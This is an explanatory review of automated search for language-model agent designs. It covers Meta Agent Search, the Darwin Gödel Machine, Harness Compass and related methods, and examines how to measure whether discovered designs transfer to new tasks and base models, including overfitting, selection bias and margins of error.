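# Transfer of automatically discovered agent designs to other base models and tasks

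## Agent designs, automated search and the measurement of transfer

A language model takes in text and produces text. To get it to do a job, such as fixing a bug in a program, engineers surround it with ordinary software that sends the model instructions, carries out the commands in its replies and returns the results. The model and this software together form an agent. The language model is called the base model, and everything else (code, prompts, tools, workflow) is the agent design, which many papers call a scaffold or harness.

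In recent years researchers have begun to let language models write agent designs. A program prompts a model for a new design, scores it on a set of tasks, stores it and repeats the process dozens of times. The weights of the base model stay fixed. The best designs score well on the tasks that guided the search because they were selected for those scores. A design transfers if it keeps its advantage on new tasks, on another benchmark, in another programming language or subject, or with a different base model. Transfer matters financially because a single search can cost about $22,000 and take two weeks. It also affects how to interpret the searches, which may find better ways of doing a kind of work or may only fit a design to one model and one test.

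### A small coding agent

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start their search from a simple agent with only two tools and a prompt. The shell tool runs a command in a Linux shell and returns the output. The edit tool displays a file or folder, creates a new file, or replaces the entire contents of an existing file, but it cannot edit individual lines. The prompt contains the location of a code repository, a description of the problem and instructions for running the repository's tests.

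Suppose the task is to fix a calendar function that returns the wrong month. The model answers the prompt with a shell command that searches the repository for the function's name. The agent's code runs the command and appends the output to the conversation. The model then requests the file, sends back a corrected version of the whole file, runs the tests, finds a failure, corrects the file again and stops. At every step, the model chooses which of the tools provided by the design to use.

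Any of this can change without changing the model's weights. The search by Zhang and colleagues produced an edit tool that displays a chosen range of lines and replaces one exact string with another, returning an error message if the string is missing or occurs more than once. It also produced a check on the finished work. If the agent has changed nothing or only test files, the code resets the repository and starts the model afresh, up to three attempts in all.

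Three benchmarks for such agents come up repeatedly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real GitHub issues from Python repositories, which human reviewers screened for solvability, and an agent solves an issue if its change passes the unit tests. Polyglot has programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, most of which require writing a single-file solution from scratch. Terminal-Bench has hard, realistic command-line tasks. There are fewer than 100 of them, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), and the leaderboard for version 2.1 requires at least five trials of each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). The software that hands out the tasks and runs the tests is also called a harness, as in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), but it is not part of the agent design.

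The choice between two hand-written agent designs can change a model's score substantially, and the better design can depend on the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several models on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each in their own minimal design, nano-agent, and in the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it inside R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym.

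### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced Meta Agent Search, in which one language model writes designs for another to run. It works like this:

1. The archive, a list of designs with their scores, starts with hand-made agents from the literature. One simply asks the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought). Another sets up a debate between several instances of the model.
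2. The designer model receives the archive and a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code. It writes a rationale, a name and a Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer, then revises its own proposal twice, looking for bugs and for too close a likeness to earlier designs.
3. The program runs the new design on a validation set, a small group of tasks that serves only the search. If the code crashes, the designer model gets the error message and repairs the design, up to five times.
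4. The design enters the archive with its validation score, and the next round begins.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the designer model and, to save money, GPT-3.5 as the execution model. They ran a separate search for each of five benchmarks: ARC (puzzles about coloured grids), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages), DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). All five consist of single questions with single answers, which are very different from tasks that involve a whole code repository.

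The discovered designs were fairly elaborate. The best one for ARC prompts GPT-3.5 for five candidate programs and discards any that fail every example. It collects comments from a simulated human reviewer and from three "experts" in efficiency, readability and simplicity, refines each candidate three times, and has the model choose an answer from the best three.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine there is no separate designer. The agent that solves programming tasks also edits the repository that holds its own code, on the reasoning that this is a programming task like any other. The archive starts with only the small agent above. In each round the program draws a parent from the archive at random, with a weight of

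w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

where a is the parent's success rate and c the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent at 50% with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, and one at 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Strong agents dominate the draw, but weak ones stay in it, because a poor design sometimes leads to a good one.

Next, OpenAI's o1 reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the benchmark's private tests for that task, and describes one improvement as a GitHub issue. The improvement must be one that would help with any repository. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), then makes this change to its own code. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase.

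Zhang and colleagues test agents in stages to save money. On SWE-bench Verified, each child agent is tested on 10 tasks and, if it shows it can edit code, on 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two is tested on another 140. The execution model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on SWE-bench Verified and the cheaper o3-mini on Polyglot. Over 80 rounds, the best success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the initial agent solved 14.2% of tasks and the discovered agent solved 30.7%.

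| Search | Designer model | Execution model | Tasks that guided the search | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, ARC | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 20 puzzles, five runs each | 25 |
| Meta Agent Search, GPQA | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 32 questions, five runs each | 30 |
| Meta Agent Search, MGSM, DROP and MMLU | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 128 questions per benchmark, one run each | 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), after diagnosis by o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 10, then 60, then 200 | 80 |
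| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), after diagnosis by o1 | o3-mini | 10, then a 50-task subset | 80 |

### What can change between search and use

The mildest kind of transfer is to new tasks from the same benchmark, where the format and the kind of work stay the same. For MGSM, Hu and colleagues used 128 questions to guide the search and set aside another 800 for testing.

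Moving an agent to another benchmark can change the kind of task it faces. An agent from a search on SWE-bench Verified has succeeded at small repairs that may touch several files, but on Polyglot it has to write a program from scratch. The programming language or subject can also change, with or without a change of benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran one search on only Polyglot's Python tasks and tested the best agent on the other languages, while Hu and colleagues moved designs from mathematics to reading comprehension. The base model can also change while the tasks stay the same, as when a design from a search with GPT-3.5 runs on Claude. Both teams report that their designs kept an advantage in most of these transfers, though its size varied widely.

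An experiment can test transfer to a new benchmark and to a new base model at the same time. Zhang and colleagues ran their Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Verified and compared it with an initial-agent score of 20.0%. The initial agent gets that score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), but it scores 23.0% with o3-mini, the execution model of the Polyglot search. So the test apparently changed the base model as well as the benchmark.

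### Gain and retained share

Write S(d, m, T) for the success rate of design d with base model m on tasks T, and d₀ for the initial agent. Then

gain(m, T) = S(d, m, T) − S(d₀, m, T)

retained share = gain(m′, T′) / gain(m, T)

where m and T are the model and tasks of the search, and m′ and T′ those of the new setting. The Polyglot agent gained 30.7 − 14.2 = 16.5 points on Polyglot. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 24.5%, a gain of 4.5 points over the initial agent, so its retained share is 4.5 / 16.5, or 27%.

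The share is above 1 if a design helps more in the new setting than in the old, and negative if it does harm in the new one. The measure is crude because a point on Polyglot and a point on SWE-bench Verified represent different amounts of work, a strong base model may leave little room for improvement, and a small gain in the denominator makes the ratio unstable. It is only worth reporting alongside the two gains.

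The choice of baseline matters at least as much, and papers mix three. The first is the initial agent, which solves 20.0%, so the transferred design's 24.5% is 4.5 points better than no search at all. The second is the best hand-made open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1. It solved 51.0% of the 200-task subset, also on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so somebody choosing an agent to use would be 26.5 points worse off with the transferred design. The third is the native design, which was produced by the search on SWE-bench Verified itself and reached 50.0%, so reusing the Polyglot design instead of searching again loses 25.5 points. The first comparison supports the claim that the design transfers, but the other two make that claim hard to defend.

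Meta Agent Search has no single initial agent to compare with, because its archive starts from several hand-made agents. Hu and colleagues usually compare with the best of them. Their top MGSM design solved 53.4% of the test questions, 14.4 points more than the debate agent (39.0%) and 25.4 more than plain chain-of-thought (28.0%). Either gain fairly describes the search, but the share of that gain retained after transfer would be meaningless unless the old and new settings use the same baseline.

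### Margins of error

A success rate p from n tasks has a standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the difference between two independent success rates has a standard error of

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives standard errors and confidence intervals by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool. This suits the study of transfer, which concerns tasks beyond those tested. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score.

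The success rates of 24.5% and 20.0% correspond to 49 and 40 tasks solved out of 200. (The total of 200 is a fairly safe inference, since 24.5% of 60 or of 500 is not a whole number.) The standard errors are 3.0 and 2.8 points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points. The gain of 4.5 points is about 1.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +12.6. Two equally good designs would show a gap at least this wide in more than a quarter of such experiments. At the same success rates, reaching 1.96 standard errors would take about 650 tasks per agent, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. The retained share of 27% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −22% to 77% even if the Polyglot gain is treated as exact.

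By contrast, the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is 6.6 standard errors, with each score measured on 200 tasks. This figure does not correct for the upward bias from picking the best of 80 candidates.

This calculation treats the two results as independent, and that is probably too pessimistic. If both agents face the same tasks, an unusually hard set drags both of them down and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller's formula for paired results takes this into account:

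SE(paired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks. Suppose the new design solved all 40 tasks that the initial agent solved and 9 more. The gain would be 3.1 standard errors, which is good evidence of an improvement. Now suppose it solved 29 tasks that the initial agent had failed but failed 20 that the initial agent had solved. The two overall scores would be the same as before, but the gain would be 1.3 standard errors. Distinguishing these cases requires task-by-task results. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single score, which gives a rule of thumb for when task-by-task results are missing. By that rule, the gain is about 1.5 or 1.6 standard errors, short of the conventional threshold.

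Pairing does not reduce the randomness of the agents themselves. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs on all 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the model's sampling temperature to zero did not make the results repeatable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

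More runs average out random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the set. Hu and colleagues ran each ARC design five times on 60 test puzzles and report 13.7% ± 3.9 for their best one with GPT-3.5. That interval is as wide as 300 independent puzzles would give. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way, because answers to the same puzzle are not independent. Sixty independent answers would give ± 8.7, and the right figure lies somewhere between the two, depending on how consistently the agent solves or fails the same puzzle.

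Tasks can also resemble one another. The 200 SWE-bench tasks used by Zhang and colleagues all come from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), and most come from Django. Miller's correction for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions share a passage. The increase need not be as large for code, but the 4.2 points above probably understate the uncertainty about how an agent would do on software in general.

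The baseline's score should be treated with as much caution as the discovered design's. In *AgentSWE* (2026), five separate evaluations of one unchanged starter agent had a standard deviation of 14.5 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 4.5 on the τ³ benchmark. A lucky or unlucky run of the initial agent can therefore hide a gain of that size, or create an apparent one without any change to the design.

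## Three views of what a discovered design has learned

A gain much larger than its margin of error can still have more than one explanation. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's string-replacement tool might help any model that edits code, or only a model that makes mistakes when it rewrites long files. Both explanations predict the same gain on the search tasks, so distinguishing them requires changing the tasks or the model.

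Researchers disagree about which explanation is usually right. The teams that ran the early searches concluded that search finds generally good ways to run an agent. Critics replied in 2026 that search mostly fits a design to one model and one set of tasks. A third group accepts much of this criticism but thinks a differently organised search can produce general designs.

### Search finds general practice

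Hu and colleagues expect learned agent designs to replace hand-made ones, as learned components have repeatedly done in the history of machine learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers once specified by hand which patterns of edges a program should look for, until neural networks learned better features from data.

Hu and colleagues argue that discovered designs can generalize because they are written entirely in code. Methods that tune only the wording of prompts tend to produce ones that are "domain-specific and difficult to generalize". Code can also express a procedure, such as writing several answers separately, criticising each one, revising them and choosing the best. Anyone can read the code to check that this procedure contains nothing about coloured grids or school mathematics. In the ARC search, this pattern appeared in round 3, and later designs kept reusing it. Ideas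 for better feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and the best design combined them. Hu and colleagues call such finds "generalizable design patterns".

They also suggest that a design can help in mathematics and reading comprehension because the model already knows enough, and many of its errors are calculation slips or invented details that checking can catch. In graduate-level science, the model often lacks the necessary knowledge, which no procedure can supply. If this hypothesis is right, a checking routine discovered on mathematics problems should help in any subject where careless errors are common.

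Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim about coding agents. Most programmers would recognise the habits of viewing a file by line range, making small edits and comparing several attempts. The search on SWE-bench Verified used no Polyglot tasks, and vice versa, so Zhang and colleagues call the cross-tests "truly held-out tests". They interpret the gains as "general skill acquisition", and take the results with different base models as evidence that the improvements are not specific to one model.

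This is a good argument that the design has not memorised answers, but a weaker one that it has learned a general skill. Both benchmarks give the agent a repository and score its work with unit tests, so a design could improve on both by handling that format better. Readable code does not prove general skill either, because a reader can see that a tool mentions no particular task but not how much its value depends on how one particular model behaves. Zhang and colleagues concede this in their introduction, writing that a testing tool optimised for one setup "may confuse the agent when working with others".

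### Search fits one model and one set of tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object to the way researchers have measured these gains. Their first complaint is about computation. A search runs an agent on the same tasks many times and often learns from the unit tests which attempts succeeded, while the initial agent in the comparison typically gets one attempt. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

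1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 30% and five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, without any change to the design. (The real figure would be lower, because agents fail some tasks every time.) Wang and colleagues therefore want the initial agent to have the same budget and feedback. It can use them to make independent attempts and have the unit tests or the model choose one, or to make a series of attempts that each build on a summary of the last. They argue that a better design should succeed more often on a single attempt. If the benefit appears only when choosing among several attempts, repeated sampling probably explains it.

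This objection applies less directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects whole designs rather than the best attempt at each task. But discovered designs can include extra attempts at a task, as the best ARC design and some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's workflows do. If such a design is compared with an agent that answers only once, the result combines the benefit of a better procedure with the benefit of more computation.

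Wang and colleagues also object to searching and testing on the same tasks. Suppose a search produces 80 designs, each with a true success rate of 30%, and each is tested on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is 6.5 points, so the highest of the 80 scores will typically be around 46% by chance, and the apparent gain of 16 points will vanish on new tasks.

Overfitting can add to this luck. A designer model that reads the log of a failed task can write the missing answer into the design, for example as a rule that applies only when a certain library is named. Wang and colleagues believe that their searches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 produced "task-specific shortcuts" of this sort, since the resulting designs brought no average gain on held-out tasks. Some search methods can also copy overfitting from existing designs. Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the method they tested, normally includes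 an agent that looks for designs other people have already tuned for the benchmark, but Wang and colleagues switched that agent off.

A search can fit a design to the base model as well as to the tasks. Hu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 did best on ARC with an elaborate system of feedback, while more advanced models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. They attribute this to GPT-3.5 being worse at judging and correcting its own answers. If they are right, part of the design found with GPT-3.5 compensates for that weakness, and a model without it would run the extra steps for little benefit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who want general designs, still write in *Harness Compass* that the best design for a model "must be re-tuned whenever the base model changes".

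Fitting a design to specific tasks can still be useful. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, Wang and colleagues let an agent rewrite its own design during each game. Agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive frames, and scored about 80% higher than with a fixed design on the same budget. Such a design doesn't need to transfer, because its purpose is to win one game. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench may be a poor place to look for better designs, since a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks that models can solve. Their failure to find a gain there is therefore weaker evidence about benchmarks where the design matters more.

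### Generality has to be selected for

An ordinary search rewards a design for its score on the search tasks. A general improvement and a trick that works on only three of those tasks can earn the same reward, so the search produces a general design only if general improvements happen to be easier to find. Hu and colleagues proposed early on to search for designs that do well in several domains at once. Three papers from August and September 2026 aim to improve transfer by changing the search: *Harness Compass*, *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026).

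The most direct change is to search on tasks that are not in the benchmarks. Wu and colleagues assembled 2,000 search tasks from GitHub, Kaggle, Linux kernel documentation and similar sources, and used 120 at a time. For every task, a reference solution had to pass the tests and an empty submission had to score zero. People then reviewed the tasks, and a language model screened out any that closely resembled the benchmarks. A rule that solves only one benchmark task does not raise a design's score in such a search. But the separation is incomplete because the benchmarks' categories guided the collection, so many of the new tasks are similar in kind to the benchmark tasks.

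Xu mixes five benchmarks in each of five rounds, taking 12 new tasks from each benchmark. The benchmarks cover command-line work, requests in simulated phone apps, questions about US Treasury bulletins, customer service for a bank and repairs to code repositories. The same model and design that attempted the 60 tasks then read the complete records and edit the design's code. An edit that helps with Treasury bulletins but breaks customer service should cause visible failures in the next batch. No task appears twice, so memorising answers does not help. According to Xu's comparison of twelve other methods, eight search on a single benchmark and four on several benchmarks of the same type.

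When Xu moves the search to a new benchmark, Xu mixes 20 tasks that the agent has already solved with 40 new ones. Engineers who train neural networks also replay old data, to stop a network from losing earlier abilities. Replay protects only the kinds of task it includes, and Xu reports an edit that broke a kind of task the replay had left out.

Xu's search hardly selects between versions, because the program accepts any new version that runs and stays within the rules, without comparing its score with the old one's. The mixture of tasks can therefore favour general edits only if the model reads the records correctly and acts on them. Xu lists this lack of validation as a drawback, and a weak model makes it worse.

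### Rules for the edits

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues search for designs using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and restrict what the designer model may write. Its instructions include a "generalization gate" that bans any mention of a specific task, test or private function, and any code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. Before each edit, the model must check the change against the question, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

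In the instructions' example, the gate forbids an edit that tells the agent to extend one format-handling branch to a second format, because that is the answer to a single task. It permits a criterion saying that the agent should count how many parts of a program depend on a wrong value, then repair the shared source if several do and keep the repair local if only one does.

The gate also controls where an edit goes. New code must perform an action, such as running a test and returning the error or installing a missing package, while advice belongs in the system prompt or memory. Code that inserts advice has to guess when the advice applies, often from vague signals such as the latest shell commands, so it may interfere with unrelated tasks. The same model writes the edits and applies the gate, so the gate will not help much if the model cannot tell a general rule from a disguised answer.

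A search can also overfit because it misdiagnoses a failure. One failed run may reflect a fault in the design, bad luck or an unusual task. Wu and colleagues run each search task three times and compare the failed and successful runs of the same task. The model then proposes changes, and each proposal gets one vote for every distinct task that supports it. The ten proposals with the most votes in a batch get priority, so fixes for recurring problems should rank above fixes for a quirk of one task. A batch has only ten tasks, however, so some proposals with a single vote may still get through. Each edit must then pass a code check, a review for task-specific conditions and a trial run on two tasks.

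Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ask the agent about its failures. The model first reads the log without the result and reports where the design hindered it. It then receives the result and attributes the failure to the design, its own reasoning, an unclear task or the environment. A separate model call checks these claims against the log and discards any that the log doesn't support. This should prevent the search from adding tools to fix failures caused by mistakes in reasoning.

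Both teams also divide the design into parts. If the prompt, tools and memory all change at once and the score rises, harmful edits can survive alongside useful ones. Wu and colleagues run separate searches for the main loop, tool use, output handling, conversation history and the decision that a task is finished, then combine the five results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues develop code and guidance separately, keep whichever version scores higher and add useful edits from the other. They still choose by scores on the 50 search tasks, so luck can influence the choice even if every edit looks general.

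Xu rejects limits on which parts may change, because fixed categories leave no room for mechanisms that nobody anticipated. Wu and colleagues think more freedom mainly makes it harder to tell which change helped. Xu does limit the size of each edit, allowing 500 new lines of code in the first round, then 441, 300, 159 and 100. Deletions don't count toward the limit. In early trials without it, designs accumulated patterns that worked only for individual tasks. A shrinking limit should leave room for basic machinery at the start and discourage special cases later, but Xu has not tested its effect separately from that of the mixed tasks.

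### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about transfer, but one design may contain a generally useful tool, a workaround for one model and a rule that fits only one task.

| Test | If search finds general practice | If search fits model and tasks | If generality must be selected for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same benchmark | Most of the gain remains | Little remains, and extra attempts do as well | The gain remains if the search used suitable tasks or limits on edits |
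| Another benchmark | The design helps wherever similar errors occur | The design brings no gain or does harm | Varied search tasks lead to wider transfer |
| Another base model | Any competent model benefits | The gain shrinks or reverses if the new model lacks the old one's weakness | General edits help, but the best design still differs by model |
| Kind of edit found | Reusable tools and procedures | Task-specific rules, extra attempts and workarounds | Shortcuts from a free search, reusable methods from a disciplined one |

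The weakest part of the third group's case is its prediction about base models. Wu and colleagues expect their designs to help other models, as do Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, but each search uses one base model at a time. If designs generalize only in the ways a search selects for, changing the model should be a harder test than changing the tasks.

The disagreements come down to five questions:

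1. Does a discovered design still beat the initial agent on held-out tasks when both have the same number of attempts and the same feedback?
2. When a design helps on another benchmark, has it become better at the work, or only at a format that the two benchmarks share?
3. Does a design help a stronger model because the procedure is sound, or does its value disappear along with the weakness it was compensating for?
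4. Which edits produce the gain when researchers test them separately, and would those edits make sense to someone who had never seen the search tasks?
5. With the same initial agent, base model and budget, do varied tasks and restrictions on edits produce designs that transfer better than those from an unrestricted search?

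## New tasks from the benchmark used in the search

If a design's gain disappears on new tasks from the same benchmark, the design never improved performance on that kind of task, and there is little point in trying it on other benchmarks or models. A false gain can come from overfitting, luck in choosing the winning design, or extra attempts.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search produces 80 equally good designs, each with a true success rate of 50%, and scores each on 60 tasks with independent errors. Each score then has a standard error of 6.5 points. A single design has about a 1 in 150 chance of solving 40 or more tasks, but the chance that at least one of the 80 does so is 42%. On average, the largest of 80 independent, normally distributed errors is 2.43 standard errors above zero, so the expected best score is about

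50% + 2.43 × 6.5 = 66%

Trying 10 designs instead of 80 only reduces the inflation from 16 points to 10, because the multiplier falls slowly (to 1.54). Scoring all 80 designs on 500 tasks each reduces it to about 5 points.

Real candidates usually face the same tasks and therefore share part of their error. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, every candidate's score rises, and so does the initial agent's. Only the rest of the error can push one candidate ahead of another. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of r, the expected inflation is

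2.43 × SE × √(1 − r)

Wang's rule of thumb that a paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of a single score corresponds to r = 0.5, which lowers the expected best score from 66% to 61%. The scores of designs that descend from one another may be more strongly correlated than this, which would reduce the inflation further.

Candidates also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose their true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error specific to each candidate has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. On average, 3² / (3² + 4.6²), or about 30%, of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, so the reported improvement is more than three times its true size.

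*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) criticises several recent systems for typically reporting the highest pass rate over many rounds, usually on a single set of tasks. The paper also estimates that in a single comparison with one run per task, a change with no real effect looks like an improvement about 60% of the time, and like an improvement of at least 3 points about 25% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2, a rule that accepts any rise in the average would have approved four of ten candidate changes, including a routine for compacting the agent's context that had never run.

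A separate validation set helps less if the search uses it repeatedly. *VERSE* (2026) uses validation results both to guide later edits and to select the final design. It warns that these results can therefore overstate accuracy, and it tests on 108 other tasks. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave validation scores to Meta-Harness, a method that searches over an agent's code, and concluded that such signals do not prevent overfitting.

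### Repeated attempts on the same budget

Wang and colleagues tested how much of a gain comes from extra attempts by giving several methods the same budget on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, all at high reasoning effort, and averaged two runs. Every method started from an agent with only a shell tool and had five attempts at each task.

The initial agent made its attempts either independently (parallel sampling) or in sequence (sequential refinement). AHE makes one attempt at every task, then revises the shared design and repeats. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that revises the design separately for each task. The table gives averages over the three models.

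| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| AHE, one design for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate design for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without unit tests, AHE scored slightly below the initial agent. The drop was largest with GPT-5.4, from 75.3% to 69.7%. With unit tests, every method did better, but AHE gained the least. On a single attempt, its chosen design solved 69.7% of the tasks, only 2.1 points more than the initial agent, even though these tasks had guided the search. Doubling the budget with Opus 4.6 did not change AHE's ranking. AHE solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling and 93.1% for sequential refinement.

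These results are a good reason not to use AHE to solve a fixed set of tasks once, but they matter less to somebody who wants a design for future tasks. A five-round search on 45 tasks uses 225 attempts, after which each new task needs one. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task, so it uses more attempts in total after about 57 new tasks, not counting validation or writing the edits. New tasks also rarely come with the tests used to grade the answer, and without those tests parallel sampling gained 4 points rather than 14. A discovered design that really added 4 points on a single attempt would therefore be worth having, even though it does worse than parallel sampling in the table.

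Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison for 11 models and three search methods on four benchmarks. They gave the initial agent as much computation as the discovered design used, and attributed any improvement to the added computation. They then disabled the shortcuts they had found in the discovered design and attributed the resulting drop to overfitting. The remaining gain was an upper limit on general improvement. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain on the search tasks, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and computation for 14%.

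Extra computation therefore explains less of the gains than Wang and colleagues suggest, at least outside Terminal-Bench. Its share was largest on CREATE, a creativity test that rewards large and varied sets of answers, where it explained between 49% and all of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified it never explained more than 23%. The calculation assigns overfitting its share first and caps computation's share at what is left, so it may understate the effect of computation where overfitting is large.

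Some designs also use computation better than the initial agent would. One edit in the Quality-Diversity paper turns off a model's extended reasoning only after the model has used up its token budget and returned nothing. This raised the success rate by 14.8 points on the programming benchmark tasks used in the search. Making the token budget 16 times larger raised it by 6.5 points, and turning off reasoning everywhere raised it by 8.6.

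In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a gain from 75.5% to 83.2% with GPT-5.5 on the Terminal-Bench tasks that guided their search, and argue that computation does not explain it. A different agent, Terminus 2, reached only 78.0% at a higher reasoning effort. But the discovered design used 22 turns rather than 11, and about four times as many tokens, on the six tasks it newly solved. They argue that the design puts the effort where it helps, which is plausible. Giving their own initial agent those extra tokens would test this directly.

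### Terminal-Bench: no gain on 34 new tasks

Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. AHE revised the design on the training tasks using unit tests, and the validation tasks were used to choose among the versions. On the test tasks, the chosen design gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. A longer search with Opus 4.6 and twice the budget produced a design that lost 0.3 points.

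With two runs on each of 34 tasks, a difference of 1.4 points is about one attempt out of 68. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired results, the standard error of each gain is around 6 points if the two runs on a task are treated as independent, and around 8 if the second run adds no information. Even with the smaller error, a design with a true gain of 11 points would miss statistical significance about half the time. The true gain would have to be about 16 points to be detected in four experiments out of five.

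Averaging the three models' results gives a more precise estimate, a gain of zero with a margin of error of about 7 to 9 points if the results are independent. A gain of 10 points across all three models is unlikely, but one of 3 or 4 is quite possible. The three results are also closer together than a standard error of 6 would normally produce. The true error may be smaller than estimated, or the agreement may be luck.

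The validation step is also weak. It uses 10 tasks, each worth 10 percentage points, so a score near 63% has a standard error of about 15 points. Choosing among five versions with scores this noisy is close to choosing at random, so AHE could have produced a better design than the one selected.

It is safer to say that AHE did not help in this experiment than that it overfitted. Wang and colleagues interpret the flat result as severe overfitting, in contrast to the improvements they saw when searching and testing on the same tasks. But those improvements averaged only 2.1 points on a single attempt, so there was little gain to lose. Their examples of memorised fixes, such as which version of the proof assistant Coq to install, come from the method that revises the design for one task at a time. When AHE worked on many tasks, it wrote rules that sound general: produce the required files early,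 copy fragile data before changing it, and check the constraints before finishing.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) shows clearer signs of overfitting on the benchmark's earlier version 2.0. GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts, made strong gains on a first set of tasks, but its changes helped little or hurt performance on new tasks introduced later.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a more sensitive setup for such experiments. For BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, it uses 100 tasks to find repairs, another 100 to approve them and 600 to score the result. It draws these sets four times and plans up to four searches on each draw. At a success rate of 50%, a score on 600 tasks has a standard error of 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 9 on 34 tasks. Repeating the search also matters because a second search from the same starting point can produce a different design.

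### SWE-bench Verified: a gain on 450 new tasks

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. They used GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning turned off and started from an agent that had only a shell tool. The score rose from 54.0% to 66.0% on the search tasks and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the held-out tasks, or 40 more held-out tasks solved.

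This 8.8-point gain is good evidence of an improvement on new tasks, at 2.7 standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent and about 3.7 by the paired rule of thumb. The design retained 73% of its original 12-point gain, but that percentage is uncertain because the original gain was measured on only 50 tasks.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also ran AHE from the same starting point. The design it found gained 9.0 points on the search tasks and 3.1 on the held-out tasks. The second gain is only about 1.3 standard errors by the same rule, so it is unclear whether AHE helps, even with 450 tasks. The two teams' results agree on AHE, the only method both tested.

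The restrictions on edits may explain why *Harness Compass* did better. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Version | Search tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's own reports on its failures added | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| With separate development of code and guidance added | 66.0% | 60.4% |

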